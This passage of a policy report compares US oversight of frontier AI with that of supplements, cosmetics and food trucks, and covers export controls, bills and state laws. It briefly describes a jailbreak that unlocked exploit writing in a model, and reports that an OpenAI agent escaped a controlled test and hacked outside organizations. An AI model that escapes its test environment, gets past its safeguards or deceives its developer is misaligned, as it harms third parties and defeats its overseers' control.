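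The main exception to the lack of advance review is for new ingredients, those not sold in the United States as dietary ingredients before October 15, 1994. Unless the ingredient is already in the food supply in the same chemical form, the company must send the FDA its safety evidence at least 75 days before selling the product. The company doesn't need the FDA's approval to start selling, but it risks enforcement if the FDA objects and it ignores the objection. *FDA oversight of dietary supplements*, from the Natural Products Association, an industry group, describes this as premarket safety authority, which goes too far if it suggests approval.

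Once a supplement is on sale, the FDA can inspect the factory, ask for a recall or go to court to have the product seized. Since 2011 it has also been able to order a recall of dangerous food, including supplements, if the company refuses. To ban an ingredient, the FDA must prove that the ingredient presents a significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury, whereas a drug company must prove that its product is safe before selling it.

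Ephedra shows how long that can take. In the 1990s, companies sold this plant, which contains the stimulant ephedrine, in weight-loss pills. The FDA proposed dose limits in 1997 after reports of strokes, heart attacks and deaths, but it withdrew much of the proposal in 2000 after congressional auditors criticized its evidence. Metabolife, a leading seller, had told the FDA that no customer had ever reported a serious illness to the company. It later handed over records of more than 14,000 health complaints, in which the auditors found 92 reports of heart attacks, strokes, seizures or deaths.

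In February 2003, Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died of heatstroke after taking an ephedra supplement. The FDA banned ephedra supplements a year later, almost seven years after its first proposal. A manufacturer sued, and the ban remained in doubt until an appeals court upheld it in 2006.

Approval before sale would probably have caught some of this. In 2003, Paul Shekelle and colleagues pooled the clinical trials of ephedra and ephedrine and found that users lost about two pounds a month more than people on a placebo, but had two to three times the risk of symptoms such as heart palpitations. The trials were too small to measure rare events such as strokes, so even a careful reviewer might have missed the worst harm. But a reviewer could have asked for larger trials before the pills went on sale.

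The case also weakens the industry's argument that older ingredients are safe because people have used them for a long time. Chinese doctors had prescribed ephedra for centuries, mostly for coughs and asthma. That history was little evidence that healthy people could safely take it with caffeine to lose weight.

Congress fixed part of the problem in 2006 by requiring companies to report serious harm from supplements to the FDA. The duty took effect in December 2007, according to CHPA's *FAQs About Dietary Supplements Regulations*. A company in Metabolife's position would now have 15 business days to pass on a report of a stroke, but it could still start selling the pills without permission.

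Some ingredients of ordinary food get similar treatment. A new food additive needs FDA approval unless experts generally recognize it as safe for its intended use. A company may decide for itself that its ingredient meets that test, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA. In August 2026 the agency proposed making notification mandatory (Masterson, 2026, *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications*). The proposal would keep the exemption from approval, according to *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (Sherman, 2026). An inspected sandwich shop may therefore sell bread containing an ingredient that nobody in government has reviewed.

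### Cosmetics

Cosmetics, which in US law include shampoo, makeup and skin cream, had even fewer rules until recently. Companies were responsible for the safety of their products, but before December 29, 2022 they did not have to register their factories, list their products or report serious harm, according to the FDA.

By July 2016, the agency had received 127 reports from customers of problems such as hair loss and itching after using WEN, a line of hair-cleansing conditioners. When its inspectors visited the companies behind the product, they learned of more than 21,000 complaints that the companies had no legal duty to pass on to the agency.

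The Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 (MoCRA) was the largest change to cosmetics law since 1938. Companies must now register their factories and give the FDA a list of their products and ingredients, though many small businesses are exempt from both. Companies must also report a serious adverse event within 15 business days, according to FDA's *Modernization of Cosmetics Regulation Act of 2022 (MoCRA)*. The FDA counts death, a hospital stay and an infection as serious, along with significant hair loss and lasting rashes. The company would now have to report the complaints about WEN that described serious hair loss.

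The act also requires safety substantiation, which means a company must keep records showing adequate evidence that its product is safe. The company chooses the evidence and doesn't have to send it to the FDA before selling the product. The agency can demand records about a product if it reasonably believes the product threatens serious harm, according to Loeb & Loeb's *MoCRA Increases FDA Oversight of the Cosmetics Industry* (2023). Most color additives, however, need the FDA's approval before a company may use them in a cosmetic.

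The FDA can now also order a recall, but only if it finds a reasonable probability that the product is contaminated, mislabeled or otherwise in breach of the law, and that using it will cause serious health consequences or death. It must first give the company a chance to recall the product voluntarily. If a factory's products are likely to cause serious harm, the agency can suspend the factory's registration, which stops it from selling cosmetics in the United States.

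In October 2026 the FDA finalized its guidance on how it will use the recall power (Ritter, 2026, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Mandatory Cosmetic Recalls*). It is uncertain how often the agency will use it. In May the agency said it had put the act into effect "mostly using existing resources" (McDowell, Ferretti and Hatahet, 2026, *FDA Signals Increased Cosmetics Oversight Through MoCRA Implementation and Other Regulatory Efforts*), which suggests that its new duties have not brought many new staff.

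### Selling on the maker's own judgment

MoCRA closed several gaps in cosmetics regulation but did not require approval before sale. A company with a new face cream must now keep evidence that the cream is safe, tell the FDA what it sells and report serious injuries, but it still decides when the cream is safe enough to sell. Shampoo makers can therefore release a product without permission, just as critics say AI developers can. The comparison with sandwiches looks much stronger if the complaint is that AI developers lack the duties MoCRA imposes.

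US law lets companies sell products based on their own judgment of safety in only two of the four trades, cosmetics and dietary supplements.

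## What the US federal government can require of frontier developers

As of early December 2026, no federal statute required a company to get a license, pass a test or file a report before releasing a frontier model, although members of both chambers of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

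President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

If only statutes count, Levine's comparison with a taco cart still holds at the federal level. But in June 2026 the Trump administration used an export control law to force two frontier models off the market in a single evening.

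### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Work on it began in April, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Developers' participation is voluntary, because an executive order instructs federal agencies and can bind private companies only if a statute gives the president that power. This order invokes no such statute, according to an article in Just Security, a law and policy journal.

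The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to set up a test and a procedure. The test is a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models," after consulting White House officials and the federal cybersecurity agency. The definition does not include training compute or any hazard other than cyber capability, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

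The procedure is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," and can work with officials to choose those partners. That first limited release may come well before the public launch. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbyist Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry."

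The order sets no standard that a model must pass and gives the government no power to delay a model that does badly. It also has a disclaimer that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." The disclaimer protects developers less than it seems to, because it applies only to that section and a later clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Another clause prevents anyone from suing the government to enforce the order. The Center for American Progress calls the administration's later use of export controls a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer. That use was certainly contrary to the spirit of the order, but the wording did not rule it out.

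The administration finished the framework in early August and did not publish it. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported the invitations on August 3. Only the companies taking part, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, would see the details, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported that outsiders did not know which models it covers, who may read it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain because its AI Security Institute also tests American models before release.

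The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, because publishing the tests would give attackers ideas and let developers train their models to pass. There seems to be much less reason to keep companies outside the group from knowing how long a review takes or who makes the decision. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a computing or capability threshold, so that developers know whether they face a review.

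### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already testing frontier models under agreements with developers when Trump signed the order. Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and many other leading developers have since joined, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida.

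CAISI cannot force a company to provide a model, delay a release or fine anyone. Its funding has also been small. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2024, when it was the US AI Safety Institute. That is less than the maximum fine for a toy company that reports a series of defects late. The June order gave the NSA the job of classifying models and did not mention CAISI.

The James Madison Institute prefers this kind of voluntary testing to new powers. It cites Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, and Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, who argued that developers could show CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. This would need no new law and would give officials time to prepare for what the model could do. Voluntary testing works well when the developer wants to know about problems. Anthropic, for example, says that the US government,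 Britain's institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards on its Fable 5 model before launch.

But voluntary testing gives a developer no assurance that it can keep selling the model. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary the government's review is, since Anthropic had previewed its model for officials and worked with them to reduce the risks, yet soon faced an order against it.

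### How the government took Fable and Mythos off the market

Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5, a more capable model for cybersecurity work. Soon after Anthropic released Fable, Amazon's security team told the White House that it had found a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, according to InfoQ (2026). In a letter Anthropic received on June 12, the Commerce Department prohibited the company from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, even one who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

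The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports of a more serious jailbreak, which gave users unrestricted use of the model's ability to find unknown vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small, but the government did not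 publish its evidence at the time, so outsiders could not judge between the two accounts.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for certain exports. Commerce often sends these letters to chip makers about particular Chinese customers, but the breadth of this one was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and export regulations let it require a license when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

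Mayer Brown doubts that these powers extend so far. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, as opposed to its source code or its weights, the numbers that training produces. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department also advised companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce control over remote access, and that bill would be unnecessary if Commerce already had such control. The firm accepts that worries about foreign intelligence services had a factual basis, but it found no precedent for a license requirement covering every foreigner in the world.

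The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also questions whether Congress meant these provisions to cover AI models. It adds that if the restrictions were legal and necessary, the government should have applied them to other companies' models with similar abilities.

Anthropic got no hearing before it had to comply. Export regulations generally let a company appeal to a senior Commerce official, but the restriction stays in force during the appeal unless that official suspends it. Congress has exempted export control decisions from the statute that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. The main legal argument left is that the department exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on that ground and others.

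The government then lifted the controls in stages. On June 26 Commerce let Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" use Mythos, but not Fable. On June 30, with the customer's suit still pending, it withdrew them for both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that access returned on July 1, 19 days after the shutdown.

Anthropic made security commitments in return, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company also proposed to give the government more access to models before release and to share more information. The government therefore got much of what the June order had only invited developers to offer, but through a licensing dispute.

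### GPT-5.6 and the request to wait

While Fable was still offline, OpenAI was preparing to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone. Instead, on June 26, it released them to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government, and said that officials had asked for this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, introduced the limited launch on social media with the words "Bad news." OpenAI called it a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later models.

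According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The company had waited 12 days since the limited release.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have sent OpenAI an export control letter. The government made a request and OpenAI agreed, so there was no legal basis to examine and no decision to appeal. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the political risk firm Stratfor, says that OpenAI acted under government pressure. That inference is reasonable, since OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose two products overnight.

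### Whether this amounts to licensing

An article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the government's steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. The president now decides what standards a frontier model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October one in Lawfare, a legal publication, so they represent one person's opinion.

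Others with different politics have reached similar conclusions. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, says the Fable directive was the mandatory preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed. Transformer, an AI news site that favors more regulation, describes the directive in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* as the worst version of a licensing regime because it was arbitrary and came after release.

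The administration presents its actions as a response to a security problem. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about strengthening cyber defenses and keeping the country's lead in AI. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said during the shutdown that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and that Fable could return to general release as soon as possible. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he withdrew the controls after his department evaluated the remaining risk of the models reaching the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

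This account is partly right that the Fable case was more like a product recall than a license. Anthropic had put Fable on sale without anyone's permission, and the government objected afterward. But Anthropic needed the government's consent to bring it back. Lutnick said his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5," according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

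The GPT-5.6 launch is a better example of "de facto licensing". OpenAI had a finished product, held it back at the government's request and launched it broadly once officials agreed. The law did not require OpenAI to wait, but refusing would have been very risky two weeks after the Fable letter.

It is less certain that the phrase describes a lasting system. Both cases happened within a month, before the framework existed. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't check whether every covered model now has to wait for approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, treat approval as the administration's "current approach" as of early December. They follow the subject closely, but a journalist's description is weaker evidence than a published rule.

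A licensing requirement that no statute authorizes is also easier to challenge. The Just Security article on the order argues that courts would quickly block a permit system with no plausible basis in law. But a developer would have to sue the government to get such a ruling, and might lose weeks of sales while it waited. Both Anthropic and OpenAI chose to negotiate instead.

### Discretion compared with a permit

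New York's food truck rules show what a developer is missing. The table compares a truck permit with the two cases from June.

| | New York food truck permit | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | City laws and health rules | Export control law, used in a new way | None cited, since it was a request |
| Published criteria | Yes, down to the size of the water tank | No | No |
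| Notice | Published rules and a pre-permit inspection | A letter that took effect the same day | A request before launch |
| Appeal | City tribunal or a hearing | An appeal within Commerce, and limited access to the courts | No formal decision to appeal |
| Way back to market | Fix the listed fault | Negotiate with the government | Wait for the government to agree |

Closing a business before hearing its side is not unusual. New York does it to food trucks that run out of water. But the truck's owner knows that the truck needs water, whereas Anthropic had to work out from other sources what the government objected to.

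Some of this difference comes from the technology. No test can show that a model is too dangerous to release the way a thermometer can show that food is being held at an unsafe temperature, so any published standard for frontier models would be cruder than the one for food. But that doesn't explain the lack of a deadline, written reasons or an independent appeal, none of which requires better science. For example, a government can promise a decision on a language model within 30 days, just as it can for a food truck.

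Discretion can also make oversight too weak. A published standard specifies when officials must act as well as when they may, and the June order has no such trigger. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, thinks the chaotic Fable ban may be a preview of how the administration will regulate AI. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, summarizes Alan Rozenshtein's argument in Lawfare that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent law on when to use it.

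The developers want clearer rules too. In its statement on the shutdown, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in statute. By late June, Anthropic and OpenAI were pressing the administration to replace case-by-case decisions with a fixed procedure, according to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026). A company that has to plan a launch months ahead may prefer strict but predictable rules to the discretion of officials, even lenient ones.

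### Promises to the White House

In September 2026 the administration returned to voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after meeting Trump, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They agreed to monitor what their models can do, give safety staff enough authority, bring in outside auditors and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding," but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

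The agreement had no dates until December, when the companies accepted deadlines from the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, each company must form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They must set minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and aim to hold their first board reviews by the same date, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). There is no deadline for the audits.

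Independent auditors could still find real problems, and breaking such a public promise would embarrass a company. But laboratories test toys against a federal standard, whereas no law specifies what an AI company's audit must cover or what happens if the results are bad.

### Bills in Congress

Three bills would give the federal government statutory power to block dangerous models. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI, according to Hashim and colleagues. The bills differ mainly in who does the testing and whether a developer needs approval in advance.

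The FRONTIER Act began in July as H.R. 9925 (Restrepo 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since revised it. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-led the original, has not formally joined the new version. The bill would have independent organizations evaluate the models but would set no binding federal safety standards. Of the three, it leaves developers the most freedom.

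Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act in the week of December 4. It also relies on independent organizations for testing, but it would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest in most other respects. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published it as a discussion draft that same week. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could stop a release. CAISI would change from a testing partner into a regulator that could limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. The commerce secretary would get an emergency power to halt models almost immediately, but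 most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months.

Most other proposals would require less, usually information and audits. A House bill introduced on June 25 would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. The Center for American Progress calls the AI Kill Switch Act and the original FRONTIER Act early attempts to address risks from frontier models and the president's power over them.

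In September, Senate negotiators were also working on a draft that would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That draft would have overridden state AI laws. A bipartisan House draft from June would have done the same for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

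Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections and take over in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. The new majority will probably be more willing to hold votes, but Trump opposed federal AI legislation as recently as September, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. So far, the three main bills have only one Republican sponsor between them, on the SAFE AI Act.

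## What California, New York and Illinois require

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but three states have. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. None sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release.

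### How the bills became weaker

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties, and required them to be able to shut their models down. It would also have required a yearly independent audit from 2026, according to the legislature's summary. Eight of the state's members of Congress asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did, objecting that its rules were based on models' size and cost instead of how people used them.

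A year later Newsom signed SB 53, the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 has no ban on dangerous releases and no shutdown or audit requirement.

New York's bill was narrowed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million penalty, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). She signed the act on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the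 amendment containing those changes on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original text with one modeled on California's and cut the maximum fines by 90%.

Illinois's SB 315 was a strong bill that met little opposition. It passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026.

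### Which developers and which dangers

The three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

Most of the duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must still report incidents, publish basic facts about a new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But only large developers can be fined for breaking these rules, so a startup with a huge computing budget and little revenue could ignore them without paying a fine.

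Catastrophic risk also has the same definition in each state. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
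- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Information available in similar form from another public source does not count, and a fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

This definition covers the bioweapons in Tegmark's story but not the AI girlfriends, because it requires a single large incident, and a chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time doesn't cause one. California regulates companion chatbots under a law separate from SB 53.

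### One release, step by step

Suppose a company with $10 billion in annual revenue plans to release a new frontier model in March 2028, when all three laws will be fully in force.

The company must first register in two states. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, but it doesn't have to cover whether the model is safe. The company renews it every two years and pays a share of the state's cost of administering the act. Illinois has nearly the same requirement, with yearly renewal. Filling out the statement involves far less than what New York City requires of a food truck vendor, who must pass an exam and bring in the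 truck for inspection.

The company must also publish a safety framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics the framework must cover, and the other two states copied the list almost word for word. For example, the company must explain how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers and how it protects the model's weights from theft. It must review the framework at least once a year.

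The laws specify which topics a developer's framework must cover but let the developer set its own standards. Two developers could set very different limits on a model's knowledge of pathogens, and both would comply. Under a food code written this way, a vendor could choose any temperature for the beef, post it on the truck and break the rules only by failing to meet it. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 10456* (2026), introduced in May by RAISE Act co-sponsor Andrew Gounardes, would address this by requiring the state to write minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028.

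The company must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a model. The report gives the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It also summarizes the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois requires these summaries in a machine-readable format. Leading developers already publish much of this information in system cards, which the laws allow them to use to meet the requirement. Because the report is due only at release, officials might not see it before customers do.

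Large developers must also send each state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are confidential and normally due every three months. Under these laws, they are the main way officials could learn about a model that the public cannot yet use. A company can choose a different reasonable schedule in California by notifying the state, but in New York and Illinois the state must agree to it.

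A frontier AI company must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the company has good reason to believe an incident has happened. In all three states, the company must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

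Employees may learn of a danger before the state does. California and Illinois prohibit frontier developers from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and update them monthly on the company's response. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. The new protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out most engineers.

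SB 53 leaves in place California's general whistleblower law, which protects any employee who reports a violation, so "illusion" is too strong. An engineer outside the safety team who saw the company lie about a test could rely on that law. The same engineer would have less protection when reporting a danger that broke no rule, which is a serious weakness in a field with so few rules. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend entirely on general law.

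| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Training compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Revenue threshold for most duties | More than $500 million a year | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident of a listed kind | Same | Same |
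| Registration | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Disclosure statement every year |
| Safety framework | Published and reviewed yearly | Same | Same |
| Report at release | Due by release day | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to people | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
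| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff | None in the act | For safety staff |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a state office handling registration | Attorney general, with the emergency agency handling registration |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
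| Power to refuse a release as unsafe | None | None | None |

One strength of the New York law that the table doesn't show is its new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. California divides the work among its emergency office, its technology department and its attorney general. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) criticizes SB 53 for having no dedicated regulator. The analysis also gives SB 53 zero for data stewardship, partly because the law doesn't address intellectual property, but it is strange to expect that of a law about catastrophes.

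### What the Illinois audit checks

The main new requirement in Illinois is a yearly audit, which, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, has no counterpart in California or New York. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire a third party every year to check its compliance with the rules on frameworks, release reports and honest statements. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, but the developer may restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

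The auditor then writes a report on whether the company substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can also ask to see the report, but the company may redact trade secrets and security details from that version too. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general read unredacted audit reports.

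An audit of this kind examines the company rather than the model. If a company has committed in its framework to test every model for its ability to help make a bioweapon, the auditor can check that the tests took place, that senior staff reviewed the results and that the published summary matches them. The Illinois act does not require testing the model itself, which would mean trying to get it to help with a bioweapon and measuring how much help it gave. A company with a weak framework could therefore follow that framework perfectly and pass the audit with a dangerous model.

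Illinois's audit still improves on California's law, under which the public has to trust a company's account of what it redacted. Unlike toys, frontier models have no federal limits to be tested against, which partly explains why Illinois started with an audit of companies' paperwork.

California took a step toward testing models in 2026, when Newsom signed two laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations," and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. A State Assembly committee analysis calls the verification organizations "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. Fathom, an AI policy nonprofit, sponsored SB 813, and several technology trade associations opposed it. Newsom's advisers later recommended making independent testing mandatory, which suggests that neither law requires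 it.

### Whether a state can refuse a release

None of the three laws lets a state block or delay a model's release because the model is dangerous. The closest requirement is the disclosure statement a company needs before it can deploy a frontier model in New York or Illinois. But neither state's law lets officials reject a statement on safety grounds, and the fine for not having one is $1,000 a day.

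The laws can restrict a release indirectly, because a company must comply with its own framework. If a company commits in its framework not to release a model without certain safeguards, doing so breaks the law. This makes voluntary commitments enforceable. But the company can weaken the commitment first without any official's approval, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change.

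### What the maximum penalty costs

For the company with $10 billion in revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.01 percent of annual revenue. A repeat violation in New York or Illinois could cost it $3 million, or 0.03 percent. For a company just over the $500 million threshold, a $1 million fine would be about 0.2 percent of revenue. New York City's fines for food vendors generally stop at $2,000 per violation, which would equal 0.01 percent of revenue for a truck with $20 million in annual sales.

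The fines apply per violation, so a company that published a misleading report, ignored its framework and hid an incident could owe several million dollars. That is well below the $17.15 million maximum for a toy company that reports defects late. For an AI company with $10 billion in revenue, Russell's proposed fine of 10 percent of revenue would be $1 billion.

A lawsuit accusing a developer of lying about catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the fine, especially if its customers include banks and governments. But in all three states only the attorney general can enforce these penalties, so the deterrent depends on that office finding out about the lie and choosing to sue.

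### California's first year

The best-known test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face and other organizations. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. In the same article, Wiener said Newsom had been wrong to veto SB 1047 in favor of a narrower law.

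The hack fell outside the law because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. Loss of control over a model or theft of its weights counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk, which has a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Such deception counts only if it happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

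Reporting rules for ordinary products are much stricter. A cosmetics company must report a customer's lasting rash, and a toy company must report a dangerous defect even if no one has been hurt. New York and Illinois copied California's definition, so their shorter 72-hour deadlines would not have helped, because the company still would not have had to report the incident.

The narrow definition also works against the law's own purpose. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators risk locking in bad rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait. In their view, SB 53 helps by making companies produce evidence that can guide later laws. This is a good defense of a law with light duties, but SB 53 leaves out most near-misses, which are some of the best evidence. They also write that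 California needs to ensure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to Anthropic and to California's emergency office, so they know the subject well but are not all outsiders.

The public cannot yet judge how much evidence the law has produced, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Starting January 1, 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of these reports with anonymous totals, and the attorney general must publish a similar one for whistleblower reports.

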